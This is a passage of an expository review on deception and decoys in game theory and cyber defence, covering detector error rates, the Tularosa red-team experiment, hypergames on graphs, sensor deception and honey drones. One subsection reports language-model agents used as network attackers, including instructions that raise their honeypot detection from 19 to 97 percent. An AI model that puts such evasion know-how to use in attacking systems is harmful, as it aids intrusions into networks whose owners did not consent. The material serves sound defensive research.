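The kind of error a detector makes matters as well as its overall quality, which Pawlick and colleagues measure by β − α. They call a detector aggressive if β > 1 − α, meaning it catches many lies but raises many false alarms, and conservative if β < 1 − α. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad for the attacker, aggressive detectors lead to more honest signals. In the middle range, the share of honest signals is β/(α + β) for an aggressive detector and (1 − β)/(2 − α − β) for a conservative one. This share is 75 percent when β = 0.9 and α = 0.3, but only 25 percent when β = 0.7 and α = 0.1, although both detectors have the same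 quality.

More honest signaling does not help the attacker here. With either detector the attacker chooses correctly 75 percent of the time, because an attacker who knows that most signals are false can assume the opposite of what they indicate. The attacker does best with equal error rates, such as 80 and 20 percent, and then chooses correctly 80 percent of the time. Pawlick and colleagues base this finding on numerical experiments and leave a general proof to later work, but it follows from their equilibrium formulas in the middle range.

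Their most surprising finding is that the deceiver sometimes benefits when the attacker gets a more accurate detector. Suppose 10 percent of the systems are honeypots, and the defender loses 100 when a production system is attacked and gains 20 when a honeypot is attacked. The defender's payoffs are invented, and the attacker's are the same as before.

| | Detector with rates of 90% and 30% | Detector with rates of 95% and 10% |
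|---|---|---|
| Attacks on production systems | 100% | 90% |
| Attacks on honeypots | 100% | 10% |
| Defender's average payoff | −88 | −81 |

With the weaker detector, the attacker ignores the alarms and attacks everything. The stronger detector is accurate enough for the attacker to heed its alarms, but false alarms now lead the attacker to spare one production system in ten. The honeypots attract far fewer attacks, but the defender loses little from this because honeypots are rare and it gains little from each one. The attacker benefits too, since its average loss from wrong choices falls from 2.2 to about 1.5. Both can benefit because the defender's losses are not equal to the attacker's gains.

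The result reverses when honeypots are common. If they make up 40 percent of the systems, the attacker already acts on the weaker detector's results. The stronger detector raises the share of production systems attacked from 75 to 90 percent and cuts the share of honeypots attacked from 25 to 10 percent, and both changes hurt the defender.

Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders should not always try to remove every clue to their deception, since clues can deter an attack. This advice assumes that the attacker can attack every system that seems worth attacking. If the detector wrongly flags a real system as a decoy, that attacker may then leave it alone. The assumption often fails in war. A gunner with two shells and ten contacts will fire both shells anyway, and a better detector makes the shells more likely to hit real targets.

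### Eighteen decoys instead of four

The gunner in the earlier example gained 100 from killing a real target and paid 20 for a shot, so shooting stopped paying when the share of real targets, r, fell to the engagement threshold of 0.2, or four decoys per real target. Suppose the gunner now has a detector that flags 80 percent of decoys and 10 percent of real targets. It leaves 20 percent of decoys and 90 percent of real targets unflagged. At r = 0.2, the probability that an unflagged contact is real is

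(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53.

A shot at an unflagged contact therefore has an average payoff of 53 − 20 = 33. A flagged contact is real with probability 0.02/0.66, or 3 percent, so the gunner doesn't fire at it.

To make shooting at unflagged contacts unprofitable, the deceiver has to bring the 0.53 down to 0.2. With D decoys for each real target, this requires

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2D) = 0.2,

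so 0.9 = 0.18 + 0.04D, and D = 18. Real targets then make up only one contact in 19.

For a detector with any error rates, the number is

D = (V/c − 1) × (1 − α)/(1 − β),

where V is the value of a kill and c is the cost of a shot. The first factor is the four decoys needed without a detector, and the second is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Shahin, Maghanaki and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Cyber Deception Strategies Under Uncertainty via Game Theory Approach*, derive an equivalent formula for honeypots, which also gives 18 for these numbers.

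When D is below a lower limit of (V/c − 1) × α/β, or half a decoy per real target, the gunner ignores the detector and fires at flagged contacts too, as the attacker did when honeypots were rare. The next table shows how both limits change if better decoys lower the share of decoys that the detector flags, while it still flags 10 percent of real targets.

| Decoys flagged | Gunner ignores the detector below | Gunner stops shooting at |
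|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4 decoys per real target | 72 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 18 |
| 60% | 0.7 | 9 |
| 40% | 1 | 6 |
| 20% | 2 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 4 | 4 |

In the last row, the detector flags decoys and real targets equally often, so it is useless and the number of decoys needed per real target returns to four. Improving the decoys reduces this number most when the detector is good. Lowering the share of decoys flagged from 95 to 80 percent reduces the number needed by 54, while lowering it from 40 to 20 percent reduces the number by only 1.5.

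Lowering the detection rate from 80 to 40 percent cuts the number of decoys needed from 18 to six, so better decoys save money if each costs less than three times as much. Shahin and colleagues argue that a defender on a fixed budget should buy fewer, better decoys as the detector gets stronger. They support this with a proof and computed examples, but no data on real decoys.

The detector also reduces the share of shots wasted on decoys when shooting is still worthwhile. With four decoys per real target, that share falls from 80 to 47 percent, because the detector leaves 0.8 decoys unflagged for every 0.9 unflagged real targets.

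The calculation treats the 80 percent as fixed, and neither player in the game can control the error rates, as *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019) notes. In practice, decoy builders constantly try to change them. An average can also hide large differences between designs. Suppose the detector catches four decoy designs every time and a fifth never. If the deceiver has built equal numbers of each, the detector catches 80 percent. Once the deceiver learns which design gets through and builds only that one, the detector catches no decoys, and the only objects it flags as decoys are real targets. The deceiver then needs just 3.6 decoys per real target, slightly fewer than if the gunner had no detector and trusted nothing.

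### The Tularosa experiment

These models assume that the receiver knows decoys exist and how common they are. *The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes an experiment on how knowing that they may face decoys affects real attackers. The participants were professional red teamers, who attack clients' networks with permission to find weaknesses. On the first of two days, each worked alone on a copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. Half the networks also had 50 decoys, which responded to scans almost exactly as real machines did but rejected every attempt to log in or break in.

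The experimenters also told some participants "There may be deception on the network" and gave others no warning, so there were four groups. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, count 139 participants and analyze 123, after excluding sessions with technical problems or a late start. The table shows three measures of progress. The experimenters counted attempts to use EternalBlue, a well-known method of breaking into Windows machines, by running the recorded traffic through intrusion-detection software.

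| Group | Participants | Average successful break-ins reported | Average EternalBlue alerts on real machines | Participants who copied valuable files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 | 9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 | 4 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 | 4 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 2 |

Decoys slowed the attackers. On networks with decoys, 52 percent of the commands that contained a machine's address targeted a decoy. Every participant on those networks set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine. The difference in reported break-ins between networks with and without decoys was statistically significant, but the difference in copied files narrowly missed significance.

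Warning attackers that there might be decoys did not protect them. Among participants who faced decoys, those who were warned chose an average of 3.4 decoys as targets in their main attack program, compared with 1.7 for those who were not. The warned participants also touched their first decoy sooner, after 12 minutes instead of 21. Some apparently went looking for the deception, and one wrote that they had wasted a lot of time on it.

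The warning did change how participants treated the decoys they found. In the unwarned group, 22 of 30 participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 11 of 30 in the warned group. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret this as less progress by the warned participants. It could equally mean that they became suspicious and moved on, which would be an advantage to them.

The researchers conclude that decoys may work even better when the attacker knows about them, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that decoys work at all. On networks with decoys, the warned group did worse on all three measures in the table, but the paper's summary of significant results compares that group's EternalBlue alerts with those of the group that had neither decoys nor a warning. The paper also makes many comparisons and omits those that were not significant. Reports conflict on which participants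 set off more alerts for touching and scanning decoys. The 2021 paper reports more among those who were warned, but *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) quotes Ferguson-Walter's 2020 thesis as finding more of both among those who were not. The two analyses may have compared different groups.

A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some participants blamed their failures on deception that did not exist. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues suspect this was because the simulated network was too tidy. A real network would have more oddities, such as broken software and forgotten machines, that a warned attacker could mistake for traps.

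### Ignorance and persistence

The warning did not make the decoys much less effective, which suggests that deception does not depend entirely on the victim's ignorance. Signaling games offer a simple explanation. A warning changes the receiver's prior but does not supply a detector. With as many decoys as real machines, an attacker who cannot tell them apart has an even chance of choosing a real one. An attempt takes a few minutes and a success may be very valuable, so the attacker should keep trying even after a full warning.

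Hu and Zhu (2023), in *Game of travesty*, argue that theory had not explained why decoys still work on attackers who know about them. They propose a signaling game based on quantum decision theory, which uses the mathematics of quantum mechanics to describe biased human choices. Their model may help explain how a warning could make decoys more effective, but this effect is the less certain part of the Tularosa results. An ordinary signaling game is enough to explain why a warned attacker still wastes time on decoys.

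Ignorance of decoys mattered more after an attack had failed. Suppose each attempt on a real machine has an independent 50 percent chance of success, and attempts on decoys always fail. An attacker who initially thinks a machine is equally likely to be real or a decoy should lower the probability that it is real to 33 percent after one failure, 20 percent after two and 11 percent after three. An attacker who has ruled out decoys stays at 100 percent and looks for another explanation.

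The participants who had decoys but no warning behaved somewhat like this. They saw 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, compared with about 1,100 in each of the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, and a few stubborn participants could account for much of it. In the earlier pilot studies, people in the same position blamed their tools or their own skills.

These participants were somewhat suspicious too. When the day ended, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues rated each participant's belief in deception from 1 to 5. The average was 3.6 with decoys and 2.2 without, a larger difference than the warning made. But only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person, who had been warned, also mistook several real machines for decoys.

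The experiment therefore does not test the extreme case of a victim who has never thought of decoys. It also used a vague warning. In the pilot studies, a specific warning to expect decoys made participants start more slowly. The participants had only a day, faced no punishment if caught, and may have been less careful than real intruders.

### Attackers that are programs

More recent experiments replace the red teamer with a language model that runs hacking tools. In *Perry* (2025), an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed about 90 percent of its commands at decoys. It stole data in two of ten trials without decoys and in none of the 30 trials with them. The low success rate without decoys makes it hard to tell whether the decoys prevented theft, but the share of commands sent to them suggests that this attacker was at least as easy to distract as the people in Tularosa.

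In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) gave such attackers much more specific information than the Tularosa warning did. They compared two versions of the same program, one with instructions describing the known signs of particular honeypots. Given almost the same evidence, the version without these instructions correctly identified 19 percent of the honeypots and the version with them identified 97 percent, while false alarms on the real service stayed at 0.7 percent.

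In the gunner's example, this would raise the number of decoys needed per real target from about five to about 132. The instructions worked as a detector, whereas the Tularosa warning mainly affected the prior. The 97 percent figure comes from widely available honeypots whose weaknesses researchers had already published, so it is weak evidence about how a new design would perform.

A program also needs a rule for using the detector's result. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker that multiplies a target's apparent value by a score for how genuine it looks, then subtracts a penalty for the risk that it is a honeypot. The attacker also considers how much of its budget it has already spent on the target. This resembles the gunner's calculation, except that the score, like a target recognizer's confidence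 score, does not fall when the defender adds more honeypots of the same kind.

Against a program with a clear goal, the position of a decoy can matter as much as its appearance. *AgentTrap* (2026) tested a honeypot that adapts its responses to AI attackers and sits beside a real weakness in a web application. The attackers' success rate against the real target fell from 95.8 to 79.2 percent, so most attacks still succeeded. In a small test reported in *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026), a program ignored the decoys beside its path and used a genuine leaked key. When Ghifiardi replaced the leak with a false key, a different program used it in 19 of 20 sessions. Removing the leak prevented the theft just as well, but the false key also revealed the intruder.

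In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate AI agent already had the correct key but chose the false one and lost its access. Honeypot alerts are reliable only if legitimate users avoid the bait.

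## Decoys and bait placed by algorithm

Ghifiardi chose by hand where to leave the false key, and the Army's CASTFOREM simulations compared only two ways of placing canvas tanks. A program can compare every possible position and work out, move by move, how a deceived opponent would respond. Abhishek Kulkarni, Jie Fu and their co-authors do this with hypergames on graphs, in which players take many turns instead of the one or two decisions each side made in the models of 1940 and 1944. Any of the deceiver's moves can therefore give the deception away.

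### A map with wrong labels

The graph is a map of states with arrows between them. A state records everything that matters at one moment, such as which computers an intruder controls, and each arrow is a move. In every state, one player has the turn and picks an arrow. Kulkarni, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Labeling*, write the graph as

G = ⟨S, A, T, s₀, AP, L⟩.

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, and s₀ the starting state. T gives the state that each action leads to. AP is a list of statements that can be true or false of a state, such as "this is a target". The labeling function L gives the statements that are true in each state.

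The deceiver's goal is a formula about the labels on game states, and the payoff is 1 if play satisfies the formula and 0 if not. The simplest goal is to eventually reach a state labeled "target". Formulas can also require events to happen in a certain order. Kulkarni and Fu (2020), in *A Theory of Hypergames on Graphs for Synthesizing Dynamic Cyber Defense*, give the example of an intruder who first gains a user's rights on one computer and then full control of another.

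Both players know the states, the moves and the goal, but the victim uses a labeling function L₂ that differs from the true function L in at least one state. The deceiver knows both functions, which makes this a level-2 hypergame. For example, an intruder might mistake a honeypot for an ordinary computer, or a drone's recognizer might label a plywood launcher as a real one.

### What one wrong label is worth

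Kulkarni and colleagues work through an example on a graph with eight states. The deceiver wants to reach state 5, and the victim wants to prevent this but thinks the target is state 2. The deception hides the real target and points to a false one, much as Operation Fortitude hid Normandy and pointed to Calais.

To find the states from which the deceiver can force a win, a program works backward from the target, state 5. It starts with a set containing only that state. It then adds every state where it is the deceiver's turn and at least one arrow leads into the set, and every state where it is the victim's turn and all arrows lead into the set. It repeats this step until it can add no more states. Without deception, the result is states 5, 6 and 7. State 4 is left out because it is the victim's turn there, and the victim can move to state 3 instead of state 5.

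The same procedure, run on the victim's map with state 2 as the target, gives states 2 and 3. The victim therefore wrongly believes that moving from 4 to 3 would lose the game and that moving from 4 to 5 is safe. To account for this mistake, the program deletes the arrow from 4 to 3, which a rational victim would never use, and works backward from the target again. The deceiver can now force a win from states 4, 5, 6 and 7, one more state than before.

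The outcome from state 1 is less certain. The victim moves there and can choose state 0 or state 4, which both look safe. A victim who always chose state 0 could avoid state 4 forever, because play would keep returning to state 1. But the victim has no reason to prefer either move, and if they choose at random with equal chances, the probability of avoiding state 4 ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Game theorists call a strategy sure winning if it reaches the goal within a limited number of moves whatever the opponent does, and almost-sure winning if it reaches the goal with probability one but may take any number of moves. By the second standard, the deceiver also wins from states 0 and 1, and so from every state that play can still reach. In a game of this kind that both players see correctly, the two standards always give the same winning states.

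The almost-sure result depends on the victim choosing at random. A program that always breaks ties the same way might pick state 0 every time and never lose, or it might pick state 4 the first time. A deceiver facing software would need to know how it breaks ties.

### Moves that raise no suspicion

A deceiver can also expose the false map by acting strangely. Kulkarni and colleagues call a deception stealthy if every move the deceiver makes looks rational according to the victim's map, until the deceiver reaches a state from which it can force a win even if the victim then learns the truth.

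A move looks rational if the player could force a win and still can afterward, or if the player has already lost. At state 3, the victim thinks that the deceiver could win by moving to state 2. If the deceiver moved to state 4 instead, the victim would realize that state 2 was not the target. A stealthy strategy therefore cannot use the arrow from state 3 to state 4, and the program deletes it too. To apply the rule, the program tracks the current state, the deceiver's true progress toward the goal, and the deceiver's progress as the victim sees it.

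Under this definition, a single irrational move ends the deception, even though a real opponent might put it down to a mistake. But no move can arouse suspicion wherever the victim believes the deceiver has already lost, though a real commander might well wonder why a beaten enemy was heading for an unguarded bridge. The definition also leaves out the decoy's appearance, which the victim could inspect. Kulkarni and colleagues leave for later work the case in which contact with a decoy reveals the true label.

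Against a recognizer alone, stealth in this sense matters little. It matters when people or planning software also follow the enemy's movements.

### Hidden actions

France in 1940 had the right map but did not account for one of Germany's moves. *Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies in Reachability Games with Action Misperception* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2021) studies this kind of error using a graph of four states. The deceiver wants to reach state 0. From state 2, the victim must move the game to state 1 or state 3. The deceiver can reach the goal from state 1 with an action called a₁, while state 3 leads only back to state 2. Only state 3 is safe, but the victim does not know that a₁ exists and thinks both states are safe.

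The deceiver could also use a₁ in state 3, but it would gain nothing and the victim would learn about the action. From then on, the victim would always choose state 3. The deceiver therefore has to use another action in state 3 and save a₁ for state 1.

Kulkarni and Fu describe the victim's learning with a rule η(X, a), where X is the list of actions the victim knows about and a is an action the victim sees. The rule gives the victim's new list, which can add other actions besides a. For example, someone who thought an opponent could jump only one or two stairs at a time, and then sees a jump of five, can infer that jumps of three and four are possible too.

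They prove that hiding actions never adds a state from which the deceiver is sure to win. A victim who knows fewer of the deceiver's actions considers at least as many states safe, so every move that is really safe still looks safe, and in the worst case the victim happens to choose it. Hidden actions can help the deceiver win almost surely, as in the example, where a victim who chooses at random will eventually send play to state 1.

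Wrong labels are more powerful because they can make a safe move look like a mistake. In the eight-state graph, they led the victim to reject the move from 4 to 3, which would have saved them. The victim who did not know about a₁ had no reason to prefer the safe move, but no reason to reject it either.

### Choosing where the decoys go

*Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (Kulkarni, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lets the deceiver choose the victim's error, which is given in advance in the examples above. The deceiver is a defender, and the victim is an attacker who tries to reach one of several targets without knowing that decoys exist. The defender can place traps, which look like ordinary states, and fake targets, which look like real ones. In the model, reaching either kind of decoy ends the attack. In a computer network, a trap could be a weakness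 that the defender has repaired but left visible, and a fake target could be a honeypot that imitates a data server.

The first example has 12 states, two of them targets, and without decoys only two states are safe for the defender. The defender then turns one state into a fake target. A nearby state is two moves from a real target but only one from the fake. An attacker who always takes the shortest route will go from there to the fake, so the defender now wins from that state. A trap in the same place would not have helped there, because the attacker would have had no reason to leave the route to the real target. From a state next to a real target, the attacker still goes to the real one.

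Kulkarni and colleagues prove that a fake target protects at least as many states as a trap in the same position if the attacker takes the shortest route. If the attacker instead chooses at random among all the moves that keep a win possible, both kinds of decoy protect the same states, and neither protects more than it would against an attacker taking the shortest route. Random choices helped the deceiver in the eight-state graph because the victim had to make only one wrong move. Here they can hurt the deceiver, because the attacker may miss the decoy and come within reach of a real target.

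The best placement protects the most states, but the number of possible placements grows quickly. Five decoys of one kind can go into 43 positions in 962,598 ways, and each way is a new hypergame to solve. The program avoids solving them all by placing one decoy at a time where it adds the most protected states. It places the fake targets before the traps. For five decoys and 43 positions, this means solving 43 + 42 + 41 + 40 + 39 = 205 hypergames.

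A method that never reconsiders its earlier choices can miss the best combination. Kulkarni and colleagues state that the method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible result under either of two conditions. The first is that no state needs two decoys together to protect it. The second adds little, because it can hold only if no decoy protects any state besides its own. In one of their randomly generated games, the program chose a first fake target that protected 75.0 percent of the states the attacker could otherwise win from, then a second that raised the share to 79.2 percent. A different pair would have protected 80.6 percent, but the program missed it because neither of its targets was the best single choice. That loss is small, but one game is not enough to tell how large such losses usually are.

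Kulkarni and colleagues also tested the method on a seven-by-seven grid in which a cat protects two pieces of cheese from a mouse. The program placed the first trap next to one piece, which protected 28 percent of the positions from which the mouse could otherwise win. A second trap near the other piece raised this to 50 percent. Traps worked best close to the cheese because many routes meet there, whereas a trap at the far end of the row would catch only a mouse that started behind it. Fake cheese can be placed farther from the real cheese because it attracts the mouse from a distance. When given one trap and one fake cheese to place, the program put the fake cheese in the center of the grid.

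These percentages count every position equally, although a real attacker would start from some far more often than from others. The mouse also never suspects a decoy, unlike many of the red teamers in the Tularosa experiment.

### Leading a robot astray

A deceiver can also leave the targets alone and mislead the victim about the victim's own position. In *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*, Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025) imagine an intruding ground robot that navigates to a protected area by the colors of six beacons. The defenders know how the robot responds to each color, and before it sets out they swap some of the colors so that it drives to a guard tower instead. Rahmani and colleagues call the deceiver's intended destination for the robot a decoy goal, although the robot is not attracted to it and may even be trying to avoid it.

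The deceiver chooses a function α, which replaces each sensor reading o with a reading α(o). Every replacement has a cost, and the total may not exceed a budget. For a given α, the probability of reaching the decoy goal follows from the equation

z(q) = Σ T(q, q′) · z(q′),

where q combines the robot's position with the contents of its memory, T is the probability of moving from q to q′ under the altered readings, and the sum covers every q′. At the decoy goal itself, z is 1. The deceiver wants the α that gives the highest z at the start.

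Finding the best way to alter the readings is hard in general. Rahmani and colleagues prove this by comparison with the knapsack problem, the task of packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Each altered reading corresponds to an item, its cost to the item's weight, and the probability it adds to the item's value. No known method solves every large problem of this kind quickly. Their program expresses the task as linear equations and inequalities with a yes-or-no variable for each possible replacement, then passes them to standard optimization software.

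In the main test, a simulated robot crosses a five-by-five grid from one corner to the opposite corner, with a hazardous cell in the middle. Seven sensors give its approximate position. Each move goes in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and sideways otherwise. The deceiver tries to steer the robot into the hazard.

| Budget, in altered readings | Probability that the robot enters the hazard |
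|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 72.0% |
| 2 | 86.1% |
| 3 | 86.2% |
| 4 or more | 86.4% |

The first alteration causes most of the damage. It replaces a reading that would make the robot continue east with one that makes it turn north, and the hazard lies directly north of that cell. After the second alteration, larger budgets add almost no damage.

The robot is easy to deceive because it follows a fixed table of readings and actions, the deceiver knows the whole table, and the robot never checks whether its route could produce the readings in the order they arrive. A robot that compared its readings with a map or a second sensor might notice the swap. The program needs far more computation on larger maps. It used more than 1.6 million variables for a 45-by-45 grid with the same seven sensors.

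### Planning for an opponent who may know

The deceiver in Rahmani and colleagues' work knows exactly how the victim will respond, but a military planner rarely does and may not even know whether the enemy has believed the decoys. Vane and Lehner proposed the hypergame normal form in 2000 for this situation. Trencsenyi and colleagues describe it as a payoff table from one player's perspective, with that player's beliefs about the opponent's reasoning added.

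Suppose a planner must send a convoy along either a short road or a long one, and has put dummy trucks on the long road. The opponent can watch only one road. The table gives invented payoffs for the planner, and the opponent's payoffs are the negatives of these.

| | Opponent watches the short road | Opponent watches the long road |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes the short road | −6 | 10 |
| Convoy takes the long road | 4 | 0 |

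The planner considers two possible opponents. One knows about the dummies and sees the same table, so it plays the Nash equilibrium and watches each road half the time. The other mistakes the dummies for the convoy and always watches the long road. The planner gives the informed opponent a weight of 0.4 and the deceived one 0.6.

These beliefs combine into a single forecast. If P_k is the weight of possibility k, and c_kj is the probability that the opponent chooses action j in that case, the overall probability of action j is

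S_j = Σₖ P_k · c_kj.

The opponent watches the short road with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.2 and the long road with probability 0.8. The short road is then worth 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 10 = 6.8 on average, and the long road is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

So far this is an ordinary expected value, and a Bayesian planner would calculate the same one. Hypergame expected utility adds an allowance for being outguessed, meaning that the opponent has foreseen the plan and chosen the worst reply to it. For an action i with payoffs u_ij,

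HEU(i, g) = (1 − g) · Σⱼ S_j · u_ij + g · minⱼ u_ij.

The number g ranges from 0, for a planner who fully trusts the forecast, to 1, for one who expects to be outguessed. The next table applies the formula to the convoy. It includes the planner's equilibrium strategy, which is to take the short road at random with probability one in five. This strategy yields an average of 2 whatever the opponent does.

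| | g = 0 | g = 0.25 | g = 0.5 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short road | 6.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | −6 |
| Long road | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The planner should rely on the dummies and take the short road as long as g is below 0.375. Above that, the planner is worried enough about being outguessed that the mixture recommended by ordinary game theory is better.

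The answer depends on the weights and g, and the method supplies neither. A staff that wanted to use the short road could justify it by choosing a low g. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and found that few researchers had adopted the hypergame normal form.

### Honey drones

Wan, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use hypergame expected utility to control decoys among surveillance drones. The decoys are meant to deceive an attacker on the ground who tries to disable the drones by flooding them with data. The attacker cannot tell which drones are decoys and chooses targets by the strength of their radio signals, preferring strong ones because more of the data will arrive and sending it takes less power.

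The decoys, called honey drones, transmit a stronger signal than the surveillance drones. Each runs a deliberately vulnerable system that accepts attacks while a separate system monitors it. When attacked, a honey drone reports which network port the attacker used, and the lead drone changes that port on the surveillance drones.

By default, the decoys, or honey drones, transmit only 5 decibels more strongly than the surveillance drones. Under the study's formula for how signals fade, the signal from a honey drone 100 meters from the attacker appears as strong as one from a surveillance drone 75 meters away. A surveillance drone any closer than that becomes the more attractive target, so the honey drones' positions matter too. The program tries to assign two to four surveillance drones to each honey drone.

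The defender chooses among ten signal levels. Stronger signals attract the attacker from farther away but drain the batteries. To choose a level, the defender estimates the attacker's behavior from how often it has used each strategy before, then calculates the hypergame expected utility of every level. The allowance g starts at 1 and falls as the honey drones report more attacks:

g = e^(−λN),

where N is the number of alerts and λ sets how quickly the defender gains confidence. The defender therefore begins by preparing for the worst and relies more on its forecast as evidence comes in.

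Wan and colleagues change the worst-case part of the formula by multiplying the worst payoff by the number of strategies the opponent has and by the probability the planner gives to the strategy that produces it. This makes no difference if the planner considers all strategies equally likely. In the convoy example, it turns the worst case for the short road from −6 into 2 × 0.2 × (−6) = −2.4, so the planner would keep taking that road until g reached about 0.52. The change thus weakens the protection against being outguessed when the planner is most confident. A planner who was certain that the dummies had worked would make no allowance for a bad surprise on the short road.

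The defender starts from the hypergame calculation and improves its choices by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and increasingly chooses those that earn more reward. The reward here is the number of surveillance tasks completed. A learning program normally begins with random choices, which is a drawback in the middle of a mission, so Wan and colleagues use the hypergame results to make promising signal levels more likely from the start. The attacker can learn in the same way and earns a reward for every task left undone, so it could in principle discover that the strongest signals are a bad choice.

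They simulated 15 surveillance drones and five honey drones over an area of 750 by 750 meters, with an attacker who could target up to five drones at a time. They ran each scenario 100 times and compared the full method with four alternatives:

- honey drones with a fixed signal strength
- an intrusion detection system, which looks for suspicious traffic
- ContainerDrone, which stops a drone's services when an attack uses too much of its computing power
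- no defense

The full method completed the largest share of the mission, up to twice as much as the defenses without honey drones. Against an attacker with a fixed strategy, it completed more than 95 percent. ContainerDrone used the most energy because it kept drones flying after they had stopped working on the mission. The full method generally used less energy than fixed honey drones, but against the attacker with a fixed strategy it used the most of any honey-drone defense.

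The twofold gain reflects both the decoys and the learning method, because the defenses used for comparison had no decoys. Honey drones with a fixed signal also performed well, so the decoys probably account for much of the improvement. All the results come from simulation, and Wan and colleagues caution that the signal settings would not carry over directly to real drones.

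## When a mistaken equilibrium lasts

An army at the front meets the same kinds of decoy week after week, and every strike on one is another chance to notice the deception. The models of the fall of France and the Normandy landings each cover a single decision, so they cannot show whether a mistaken belief would last through a second one. In hypergame theory, players have no reason to revise their view of the game as long as their opponents act as expected.

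### When nothing unexpected happens

Bakker, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems*, write the condition as

p(A, x_B) = x_B and p(B, x_A) = x_A,

where x_A and x_B are the strategies that players A and B actually follow, p(A, x_B) is the strategy A expects from B, and p(B, x_A) is the one B expects from A. The condition concerns only behavior. The garrison that guards the only road it knows satisfies it, although its map lacks a track that the besiegers know about.

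Sasaki and Kijima illustrate the condition with a couple who choose between a boxing match and a concert without talking to each other. The boy prefers boxing and the girl prefers the concert, but each would rather go together than alone. If he wrongly thinks boxing doesn't interest her at all, and she wrongly thinks the same about him and concerts, he goes to the concert to be with her and she goes to the boxing match to be with him. Both learn at once that something is wrong. If he instead wrongly thinks boxing is her favorite too, while her mistake stays the same, both go to the boxing match, as both expected, and they can repeat the mistake on every later date. It lasts until someone volunteers the truth or one of them becomes frustrated enough to ask.

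*Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) classifies the missed date as a weak hypergame Nash equilibrium, because each player's choice belongs to some equilibrium of that player's own game. The shared trip to the boxing is a strong one, because the whole outcome is an equilibrium in both games. *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework* (Cheng, Chen and Hong, 2021) draws a related distinction between strategic stability, in which no player wants to change their action, and cognitive stability, in which the players also keep trusting their view of the game.

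Sasaki and Kijima prove that if players are wrong only about each other's preferences, every outcome that is stable in this sense is also a Nash equilibrium of the true game. A deceiver who distorts only those beliefs therefore cannot keep the victim forever in a position that the victim would leave on learning the truth. Such mistakes can still leave players worse off, because the true game may have a better equilibrium. In another of their examples, both players stay at their third choice although the true game has an equilibrium that is the first choice of both.

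This limit does not apply to decoys, because the proof assumes that players know their own payoffs, whereas a gunner who shells a plywood gun is wrong about the value of that shot.

A deceiver can also work to meet the victim's expectations. Bakker and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm identified in 2010 that damaged uranium enrichment equipment. It fed false data to the control system to disguise its actions and limited its attacks to avoid detection. Destroying the machines outright would have been easier but would have ended the deception.

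### What a surprise teaches

When an opponent does something unexpected, the player has to decide which of their beliefs about the game was wrong. *Evolution of the perception about the opponent in hypergames* (Gharesifard and Cortés, 2010) proposes a rule called swap learning. If the opponent moves to an outcome that the player thought the opponent liked less than the current one, the player swaps the two outcomes in the ranking they attribute to the opponent.

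For example, a garrison commander believes that the besiegers' preferences, from most to least preferred, are staying in camp, digging trenches, and storming the walls. When they storm the walls, the commander swaps the first and last entries, so the believed order becomes storming, digging, camping. If the true order is storming, camping, digging, the swap corrects two comparisons but spoils one, because the commander had correctly believed that the besiegers preferred camping to digging.

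Gharesifard and Cortés prove that, if the players are rational, swap learning reduces the overall mismatch between a player's beliefs about the opponent's preferences and the opponent's true preferences. Swap learning can also make the player's beliefs about which outcomes are stable inconsistent, so they add a modified rule that avoids this but reduces the mismatch only in some hypergames.

The guarantee fails if the opponent makes a move it dislikes to give the victim a false belief. Gharesifard and Cortés, in *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information*, study a deceiver who knows the victim's game and wants the victim to give up a particular action. Suppose the commander often sends out raiding parties, believing that the besiegers would rather stay in camp than storm a half-empty fort. The belief is correct, because an assault would hurt the besiegers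 more than the raids do. But if they storm the fort once during a raid, the surprised commander wrongly concludes that they prefer storming and stops raiding.

A stealthy deceiver may have to wait before making the surprising move that creates the false belief. Each surprise changes the victim's beliefs and makes its next response harder to predict, so the deceiver makes only expected moves until then. Gharesifard and Cortés give an algorithm that looks for such a sequence of moves and recalculates if the victim departs from it. In their example, which has 50 possible outcomes, the deceiver plans four expected moves, two by each side, before the surprise. The deceiver estimates a 52 percent chance that play will follow this path.

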